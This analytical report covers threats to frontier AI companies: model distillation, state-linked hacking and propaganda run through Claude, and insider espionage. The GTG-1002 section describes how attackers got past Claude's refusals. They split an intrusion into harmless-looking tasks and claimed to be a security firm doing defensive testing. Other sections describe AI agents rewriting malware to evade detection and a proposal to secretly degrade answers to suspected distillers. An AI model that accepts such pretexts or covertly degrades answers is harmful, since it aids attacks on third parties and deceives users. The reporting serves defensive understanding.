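After Anthropic's February announcement, Elon Musk accused the company of "stealing training data at massive scale". American AI companies trained their models on books, articles and websites, often without asking, and many authors and publishers have sued them. Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied.

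Just Security replies that Chinese companies used tens of thousands of false accounts to get around explicit bans, and that authors harmed by American companies can sue them. It adds that the US government's interest in keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military doesn't depend on American companies' conduct. This last point is the strongest, but it justifies government action without answering the charge of double standards. A company that says it may train on anything it can read has a weak moral case against a competitor that trains on its answers, though it has a better case against fraud.

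### A commercial grievance as a security issue

Adversarial distillation is a better fit than the military contracts of 2024 and 2025 for the claim that attacks push companies towards the state. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the campaigns, reported them to lawmakers and agencies, and asked for help that no company could provide for itself, such as government intelligence on the attackers and penalties for foreign companies. Anthropic's head of public policy welcomed the White House's April memo while the company was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, so Anthropic evidently wanted the government's protection even as their commercial relationship was breaking down.

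The requests would also help the companies commercially. Chinese developers give away or sell cheaply models that compete with Claude and ChatGPT, and sanctions would weaken those developers whether or not distillation explains their success. Anthropic used its February report to defend chip export controls, which it already supported. It argued that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips and that the copying makes the controls look less effective than they are.

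Anthropic argues that distilled models may lack safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It reports that in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous capabilities even from exchanges that had little to do with those subjects. This finding deserves independent testing because, if it holds, distillation would endanger the public as well as harm the companies. Sokhansanj has proposed that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, check whether distillation adds to what people can already do with freely available models.

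### Detecting distillation and sharing the evidence

Anthropic looks for large volumes of similar prompts about a narrow skill, spread across accounts with related payment details or timing. It tries to trace the whole network to one organisation, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity, though resellers have learned to pass these checks.

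Companies can also make the answers less useful to a student model. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic has made it harder for new accounts to expose the full reasoning by altering earlier parts of a conversation. Stronger safeguards may also redirect a campaign to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

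That case also shows why a single company's defences are not enough. A distiller can divide its requests among several American models and buy access through different cloud services, so each provider sees only part of the campaign. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts with the companies whose models it sells. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many models, can also hide who the original customer was.

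The Frontier Model Forum has begun helping its members share information, although xAI was not a member when CNAS published its study in June. Companies worry that cooperation could break competition law or the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may reveal about customers' messages. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies can share technical warning signs, such as coded fingerprints that identify suspicious prompts without revealing their text. It also wants the NSA to tell companies who is behind disguised accounts.

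The September advisory called for more information sharing but, according to SecureWorld, did not settle who would organise it or what legal protection companies would have. Government help with the companies' defence has taken longer to arrange than their sales to the Pentagon, for which the government had contracts and officials ready.

### Sanctions and new laws

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22, 2026, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities. Lawmakers were still considering penalties in early September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

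The administration could act without a new law. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, then limiting cloud services, and finally imposing sanctions that would freeze the companies' American assets. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it, because the aim would be to change the companies' behaviour.

Adding a company to the Entity List might not achieve much. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, yet Anthropic counted millions of exchanges with it in the summer of 2026. CNAS explains that the department does not treat answering questions through an online model as an export, so a listing may not require an American company to refuse a listed customer's requests. Broader sanctions could close that gap, though resellers can return under new names.

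The government has also held back for diplomatic reasons. In mid-June it was preparing to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but did not go ahead, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report that Uren cites. China could respond by restricting exports of rare earth metals, which American manufacturers would struggle to replace. Uren doubts anything short of cutting off everyone's access would stop the resellers, since ordinary Chinese customers would keep paying them even if every AI company stopped distilling.

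### What tighter access costs honest users

Identity checks take time and exclude people who can't produce the right documents or don't want to give them to an AI company. Limits on heavy use also affect customers who aren't distilling, because a company that runs thousands of automated tasks, or a researcher who compares models on a large set of questions, can produce the same traffic pattern as a distiller.

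The agencies' most contentious recommendation is that AI companies secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. Secrecy matters because a distiller who noticed the change would move to another account. The agencies say companies should tell legitimate researchers about changes to their answers. But The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Someone using the model to check a contract or a medical paper could be harmed by a resulting mistake.

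Small companies and universities use distillation to build cheap, open models. Sokhansanj warns that broad legal rights over a model's answers would let a few large companies decide who may compete with them. Rules against false accounts and stolen credentials would not restrict those smaller developers.

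## 2025–2026: Hacking with the companies' models and feeding them disinformation

Distillers buy a model's answers to build a competitor. State-sponsored hackers and propagandists use the same models to do their usual work faster, and most of their victims have no connection with the AI company. The company supplies the tool but also has a record of what the attackers typed.

### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

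In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent against about thirty targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into only a few of them. Anthropic gave thirty as the approximate number of attempts, but CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by reporting at least 30 breaches.

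The hackers first built software that passed tasks to Claude and collected the results. After a human operator entered a target, Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers split it into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a security firm with a defensive test.

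Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people needed for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. The 80 to 90 per cent figure doesn't account for difficulty, though. Klein told CyberScoop that building the software was the hardest part and that people did it. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

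The day after publishing its account, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

### What outsiders could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces an attack leaves behind. As *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, an organisation that finds the same tools or attacking computers in its own records can infer that the same campaign hit it. Beaumont also said the techniques were standard and that existing security products could detect them.

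Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. This was a reasonable way to warn those organisations without telling the hackers what had exposed them. But it did not help potential victims outside the group, and independent researchers still could not test Anthropic's conclusions.

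Anthropic had high confidence in one of those conclusions, the attribution to China. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not reveal all the evidence. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

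A private contractor could keep office hours just as a ministry does, so the hours are weak evidence of who paid for the work. The overlap with earlier state hackers is better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details. "State-linked" is therefore a safer description than "state-sponsored", given the public evidence.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that Chinese state hackers used an American model because American technology was the most advanced. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found their choice odd because they could have built their own model and avoided detection. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. However, the hackers had routed their activity through a network designed to hide it, which makes her explanation less likely.

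### A Russian-speaking group and Ukraine's drones

In September 2026, Anthropic gave much more detail about a Russian-speaking group it calls GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

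The hackers were particularly interested in drone technology. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days reverse-engineering the system to learn how it was designed and who supplied its parts.

To reach people indirectly, the hackers broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. They redirected guests' devices to their own servers to try to install malware, and looked for guests connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

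The group used AI at every stage, most worryingly to avoid detection. Normally, once security products can detect a malicious program, attackers need time to rewrite it. This group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its programs and rewrite them until they were no longer detected. Anthropic argues that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, change their programs faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

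Defenders were already slow to fix flaws. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified to Congress alongside Graham, cited a study in which organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks. Attackers began mass exploitation of known flaws after a median of five days. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but they suggest that many organisations would struggle to keep up even if AI gave hackers no new techniques.

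Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian intelligence hackers who had stolen Microsoft executives' emails. An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) dropped this qualification and named Midnight Blizzard as the culprit, while the Reuters article below it said only that the group's methods were consistent with Midnight Blizzard's.

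"State-linked" is again the right label, though outsiders had more evidence to examine than in the GTG-1002 case. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise and the names of the malicious programs, and Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi technique in July.

### When skill no longer points to a state

Investigators have long treated an attacker's skill as a clue to who is behind an operation, because few groups outside governments could afford large teams of experts. Anthropic says this clue is no longer reliable now that AI can do much of the experts' work.

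One of its cases shows the difficulty. Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in the city of Changsha, used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and to survey foreign government networks. They targeted about fifty organisations. Two of the hackers were undergraduates. One of these students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

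The hackers' automated agents also collected public American military documents, which would interest an intelligence service. But Anthropic reports that the hackers' own hands-on break-ins were all at organisations inside China, which would be unusual for foreign espionage. The students may have been working for the state, for a contractor that hoped to sell to it, or for themselves. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a sponsor.

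Criminals have also attacked the AI industry directly. A Russian-speaking group that had robbed hotel booking and financial technology platforms tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its access keys for several companies' models. The group then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

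That group apparently wanted money, but a state could use the same method or buy the access from criminals. Stolen keys also make attribution harder, because the AI company sees the activity under the name of the customer whose key was stolen.

### Google's findings and the limits of watching accounts

Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers linked to China were installing AI models on cloud networks they had broken into, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). This makes their activity harder to detect. An AI company also can't use an account ban to stop someone who runs a downloaded model on a hijacked server.

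In another case, attackers took over a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal passwords and access keys in less than six hours. They used a dashboard to organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets, some of which gave access to AI services. The article does not say that these attackers worked for a state.

If more hackers run their own models, companies such as Anthropic will see a smaller share of the attacks. The accounts these companies ban will increasingly belong to attackers who are careless, lack their own computing power or need the best available model.

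### What an AI company learns about foreign spies

Security firms usually study an attack after it has reached a victim, but an AI company may see the attacker preparing it. People who want a chatbot's help explain what they are doing, upload documents and paste in the errors they need to fix. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and summarized the activity on each.

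Some users revealed how foreign security services work. A Chinese state security bureau had Claude write a manual on using AI for surveillance, according to Anthropic. Two Iranian units that shared no staff or code separately asked for help with the same problems in a central system for managing surveillance cases. An outsider could learn from those requests alone that the system existed, who used it and what was wrong with it.

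In another case, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants close to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China, and Beijing regards these units as terrorist groups. The operator had Claude turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because of money problems, separation from their families or disillusionment. The profiles also noted which targets still had relatives in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could put pressure on them.

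Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Even so, Western intelligence services would normally need an informant or an intercepted message to learn this much about a recruitment attempt in progress.

Such records give an AI company something to offer a government, as Google's network data reportedly did in 2010. A company with a popular chatbot may also know what hackers plan to do next. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic to testify about GTG-1002, it recognised the company's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the campaign.

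This monitoring also covers many people who have done nothing wrong, because a company has to examine a lot of ordinary use to find a few spies. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. Customers abroad may worry that their requests could reach American agencies, as Google's users did after Edward Snowden's leaks. An AI company could lose foreign business because of that worry, even if it shares nothing about honest customers.

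### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Graham testified under oath on December 17, 2025, that Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Graham also said the hackers had broken into neither Anthropic nor Claude's code, so the case is evidence of misuse rather than theft.

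He called on the government to expand its testing of AI models for dangerous abilities and give that work a permanent legal basis. He also called for stronger channels for AI companies and the government to share threat intelligence, like those used for power grids and other critical infrastructure. In arguing for these channels, he told the committee that all American frontier AI companies were targets for infiltration by states and others. Finally, he asked industry to give network defenders better AI tools.

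Anthropic had asked the White House for similar channels in March 2025, six months before it detected the GTG-1002 campaign, and American agencies were already using Claude. This timing weakens the idea that the campaign pushed Anthropic towards the government. The campaign did give the company a concrete example to support its earlier request, and an audience in Congress.

Graham also used the case to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips, which Anthropic already supported. Chip controls would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the hackers used an American model running on American computers. He answered that attacks would be much harder to detect if China could train models better at hacking than the American ones. That is a fair argument about a possible future threat, and Google later found that hackers were running their own models, which supports the part about detection.

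The government was not well placed to meet the request for closer cooperation. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire in January 2026. Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on one of the two subcommittees that held the hearing, wanted to extend it for ten years. Bennie Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, said CISA had lost hundreds of employees in 2025 and that the administration had tried to dismiss the staff who worked with private companies.

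### Writing propaganda with a chatbot

Anthropic's September 2026 report also described nine influence operations, which it defines as efforts to manipulate public debate by deception, usually while hiding who is responsible. It rated most of them on the six-category Breakout Scale. The lowest category is for content confined to one community on one platform, and higher categories mean the content spread further.

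| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks ran it | Reach category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio and posts in the Central African Republic | Russian state-directed network | 4 |
| News and broadcast copy for Russian state media | Individuals who supplied or worked for the outlets | none given |
| "Cognitive warfare" plans and posts | Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics | Someone linked to UAE officials | 3 |
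| Fake news videos in Bangladesh | One person supporting an opposition party | 3 |
| About 70 fake news sites on six continents | French advertising agency | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Turkish technology company | 2 |
| Impersonation and recruitment in Iran | People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | One local marketer | 1 |

Four of the nine had links to governments. The highest-rated one was built around a radio station reportedly founded by the Russian mercenary company Wagner in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker used Claude to write scripts and posts that attacked France and praised the country's president. The same person also used Claude to draft contracts requiring staff to be loyal to "Russia and its contingent" and to decide which employees to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as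 militants, so the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources.

The operation linked to the United Arab Emirates had about 300 fake social media accounts and files on 18 members of the European Parliament. It also wrote testimony that didn't mention the UAE for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The overview of Anthropic's report describes the testimony as delivered, but the report's account of the case says the company couldn't confirm that.

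Chatbots make propaganda faster to write, but they do not guarantee it an audience. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic examined attracted little visible interest. The operations that reached the most real people used radio stations and state media that already had audiences.

Anthropic's cases may not be typical, since it chose the most notable ones and could only see operations that used Claude. It also stopped some operations before they could build an audience, which may partly explain their low ratings.

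### Writing propaganda for a chatbot

Propagandists can also write for chatbots instead of people. AI companies train models on text from the web, and many chatbots search the web before they answer. If a state publishes the same false claim on dozens of sites, a chatbot may treat the sites as separate sources and repeat the claim to someone who has never visited any of them. The Breakout Scale would not capture this effect, because it measures how far content spreads among people.

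Several of the operations Anthropic reported used methods that would also suit feeding disinformation to chatbots. The Malaysian platform copied articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, removed the outlets' names and presented the text as independent local reporting. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings. A former Sputnik Moldova editor's stories appeared on several outlets, which seemed to confirm one another. However, Anthropic describes these operations as attempts to influence people and does not report that a chatbot repeated the claims.

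How often chatbots repeat such claims probably depends heavily on the questions people ask. A search for an obscure rumour may turn up almost nothing except the sites that invented it, while a search for a major event turns up plenty of reliable reporting. Tests that use only rumours should therefore produce higher failure rates than tests that use ordinary questions. Counting every citation of a propaganda site as a failure, even when the chatbot cites the site to reject its claim, would also raise the rate.

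### Disinformation about the companies themselves

A foreign government could use similar methods against an AI company by spreading false stories about its data centres or secretly promoting a competitor. Anthropic's nine cases dealt mainly with wars, elections and political movements, and none was about an AI company.

An influence operation depends on deception, so an opinion that suits a foreign government is not enough to prove one. Residents who oppose a data centre because of its water use are taking part in ordinary politics, as are people who recommend a Chinese model because it is cheap. This remains true even if foreign state media repeat what they say. AI companies have an interest in presenting their critics as foreign agents, so anyone making that accusation should have evidence such as hidden payments or networks of fake accounts.

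### Whether disinformation brings companies closer to government

Anthropic seems to have turned to the government much less in response to disinformation than in response to hacking or the copying of its models. It sought government help after the distillation campaigns and asked Congress for new channels after GTG-1002, but its accounts of the nine influence operations contain no similar request.

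Those accounts also suggest that Anthropic relied on different partners. Anthropic says it generally shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but in the influence cases it describes sharing technical details with other companies, researchers and the platforms that carried the content. It found the Central African operation through a tip from independent investigators and the Kenyan one through a tip from OpenAI. In its account of a criminal hacking group, Anthropic does say that it contacted government authorities.

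One likely reason is that propaganda written with Claude does Anthropic little direct harm, whereas a copied model helps a competitor. Social media platforms can also remove fake accounts without government powers. A government that helps decide which political messages are deceptive may be tempted to act against its critics, and some governments run propaganda operations themselves.

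## 2026: Spies, hidden recorders and false job applicants

Monitoring chatbot accounts for foreign hackers doesn't help an AI company detect a device that someone with a staff badge hides in a meeting room. On September 30, 2026, staff doing a routine check of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters found a small audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. Over the next two months, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with eavesdropping and a Russian with spying on employees of Palantir. Nvidia's chief executive resigned after reports that intelligence officials were examining one of his relationships. The evidence that a state was involved varies widely among these cases, and none has reached a verdict.

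### The recorder at OpenAI

The recorder was a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Whoever planted it had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the television. Prosecutors say the device could not exchange data with the television, so the port presumably only supplied power. The recordings on the card were encrypted.

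OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", while the Financial Times called it rudimentary. Both descriptions are fair, because the board is an ordinary hobbyist part that someone had set up carefully. Nothing about the hardware suggests that it required a government's resources.

OpenAI used its own models to examine the recorder and work out who had planted it, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. It also put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, looking behind the television on October 5. That day staff found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in an unattended bag in another room. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him.

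Investigators say Alfozan asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms and calendars, and used his wife's chatbot account to learn how to build a voice-activated recorder. By late November they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Prosecutors said he had made transcripts with AI, sorted the files by date and uploaded some to Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). His phone held pictures of a confidential document about a business partnership.

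OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, commercial plans and dealings with governments, and a recorder can capture a training method if someone explains it aloud.

A grand jury indicted Alfozan on October 27 for intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. It did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or with economic espionage. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

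### Whether Saudi Arabia was involved

American officials treated the case as a security matter from the start. Attorney General Todd Blanche described an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications", but did not accuse the Saudi government.

CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported on an October court memo in which prosecutors said Alfozan had exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join an AI initiative. He agreed, but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh. A member of the Saudi military later booked and paid for his wife and son's flight, according to the memo.

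*Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, summarised further allegations from the Financial Times. Alfozan had repeatedly asked OpenAI's Codex tool about the company's meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. Ministry officials had visited OpenAI on September 9. He was in contact with the minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco that month. At least one recording captured a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

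Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no covert ties to the Saudi state. The contacts may have been innocent, since he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer. He could easily have known a minister without working for him. His alleged questions about internal discussions of Saudi meetings are harder to explain that way, but someone who planned to join a Saudi AI venture might have wanted the answers to help his own career.

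In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for another government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later, one of the prosecutors said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are compatible because prosecutors would still have to prove that he stole the material.

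Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail in October because he might flee, but released him on a $1 million bond on November 24, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Vince Chhabria, the judge who overturned Linwei Ding's espionage convictions, had also questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Prosecutors objected that the defence was assuming, "without support", that the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which drew on CNBC's coverage.

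So far, prosecutors have charged Alfozan with eavesdropping and alleged that he had contacts with Saudi officials. They have not alleged that any of those officials asked for or received a recording, or that this was a Saudi operation.

In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, according to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023). Prosecutors also accused a Saudi engineer at Twitter of looking up users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help locate a person. The case shows that Saudi Arabia has recruited inside Silicon Valley, but it is not evidence against Alfozan.

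A person can also send data to a rival state without working for it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to places including Iran (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). The charges were trade secret theft, conspiracy and obstruction of justice, none of which requires proof that the engineers meant to help the Iranian government.

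### The Russian outside Palantir's offices

In the Palantir case, prosecutors do allege that a state was responsible. A federal grand jury has indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian national, on one count each of interstate stalking and identity document fraud, both connected with work as a Russian agent. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The Justice Department did not name the targeted company, but a person familiar with the investigation identified it as Palantir, according to *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

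Prosecutors say D'iu crossed into Texas from Mexico in July and searched for employees' home addresses in August. In early September he followed two employees from the company's offices in Palo Alto on consecutive days. He followed one for nearly 50 kilometres and stopped only after she called the police. He also photographed employees' computer screens in a nearby coffee shop. FBI agents later found a false US passport, about $18,000 in cash and ten handwritten addresses, at least five of them linked to employees' homes.

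The evidence that he was working for Russia comes partly from his alleged accomplices, who prosecutors say told him he was working for "the Motherland". They also told him to set up his computer near the offices so they could try to get information from employees. San Francisco's top federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, called this a "state-sponsored operation" to punish the company for helping Ukraine.

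No jury has tested these allegations yet, and accomplices can lie about whom they work for. Prosecutors will have an easier case if they can identify a Russian agency that gave the orders or paid for them.

A person familiar with Palantir's thinking said the attempted breach had failed and would not change the company's support for Ukraine. If prosecutors are right about the motive, Palantir was attacked because it was already supplying a government at war, which reverses the usual argument about AI companies and the state. Frontier AI companies that sell to armed forces may therefore give hostile states a new reason to target their staff, even if nobody wants to copy their models.

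### Phishing in an Anthropic employee's name

In February 2026, an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email that appeared to come from a senior Anthropic employee. The sender asked for feedback on the military use of Claude. According to the security firm Proofpoint, the real sender was a hacking group it calls TA419.

Stan (2026) reported in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that from July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and as a former State Department economist. It invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. The group sent malicious files and tried to obtain passwords in later messages, when a target who had replied to the first email was already in what seemed to be a conversation with a colleague.

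Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in this campaign, at organisations such as think tanks, universities and law firms. It concluded that the hackers were interested in how the United States makes policy rather than in stealing technology. An outside adviser's mailbox might contain a draft export rule, or an AI company's private views on it, and might be less well protected than the company's own systems.

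Proofpoint linked TA419 to China by its malware, servers and choice of targets, which make "state-linked" a reasonable description. But hackers can copy or share malware, and lobbyists and other governments are also interested in policy experts. Nobody has announced charges, and China regularly denies hacking the United States. The hackers used an Anthropic employee's name, which didn't require breaking into Anthropic.

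### Applicants who lie about who they are

Before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors might pressure employees after they joined, as Constantin reported.

Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that false applicants had already approached it, and a company can be liable for false statements about its past. The possible threats listed in such a filing are weak evidence that any of them is likely, because investors can sue over concealed risks and companies therefore have good reason to list every conceivable danger. Anthropic did not say in that statement how many false applicants there were, whether any got a job or who, if anyone, sent them. People also lie about their identity to hide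 a criminal record or to work in a country that would not let them in.

North Korea runs the best-known state scheme of this kind. Its workers use stolen or borrowed American identities to apply for remote programming jobs. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it switched on and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. The employer sees an American internet address and pays into an American bank account, but most of the money ends up in North Korea.

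A US court sentenced one such accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. She had pleaded guilty to helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies in a scheme that earned over $17 million. Her case shows that the method can work, but not that it has worked at a frontier AI company.

Unlike ordinary espionage, the scheme seems to be mainly a way to earn wages. A worker who wants the salary has a reason to do the job well and avoid attention. But the same worker has legitimate access to the employer's code, and some have copied data and demanded money for it after losing their jobs. At an AI company, a government could tell such a worker to look for training methods instead.

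### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia designs the chips on which most frontier models run. On October 29 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials were examining a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former head of Megaspeed, a data-centre company registered in Singapore. Officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security, according to press reports summarised by Chakraborty in the Indian Express. Huang resigned in November.

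Nobody had been charged at the time of that account, and Huang was not a suspect. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Chinese state media called the spying claim baseless. The Singapore government said it had investigated the former Megaspeed executive over possible false declarations in server purchases, but not for espionage.

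A US House committee called her a "publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset". The phrase refers to press reports based on officials' suspicions, rather than to a finding of the committee's own. Nobody has published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the suspicions are right.

The relationship became a security matter because of what Huang knew and whom he could influence. He advised President Trump on science and technology and had lobbied for permission to sell advanced chips to China. Investigators reportedly wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence was using the relationship to learn how Nvidia allocated its chips, when it would deliver them and how it was lobbying on export rules.

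Megaspeed was also Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia and rented computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether it was helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia said it had no evidence that chips had been diverted. A company can break export rules without employing a spy, and renting computing power to a Chinese customer abroad may be legal.

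### What CrowdStrike's figure measures

These cases are too few to show how often states target technology companies. More broadly, the security firm CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that China-linked hackers carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) summarises the report.

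CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, so an alarming figure is good for its business. It also has expertise, because its products record attacks on its customers' computers. But it can count only the intrusions that it detects and can tie to a government. The Chinese share will be too high if CrowdStrike recognises Chinese groups more easily than others or has more customers that interest China, and too low if Chinese groups are better at hiding.

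The figure is also a share rather than a number of attacks, so it would stay at 58 per cent if every state doubled or halved its hacking. It covers technology companies in general, a much larger group than frontier AI companies. CrowdStrike thinks the hackers want intellectual property and AI capabilities, but also access to the companies' customers. An intruder at a cloud provider may have no interest in the provider's own secrets.

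The report supports the view that China is the leading state threat to the industry. Five China-linked groups targeted technology more than any other sector, and one of them tried common passwords against more than 340 organisations, most of them American. The report also shows why companies should prepare for other states too. North Korean hackers compromised Axios, a free software package that programmers download about 100 million times a week. An AI company could install a compromised package like that without the hackers targeting it.

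### Closed floors and former spies

AI companies have responded partly by hiring former spies and counterintelligence officers. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by Constantin. In 2025, OpenAI had put a veteran FBI official in charge of corporate security.

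The companies are also changing their offices. OpenAI has closed off some areas with turnstiles and what the Financial Times called "tented spaces", and it keeps meeting rooms for visitors apart from those for staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

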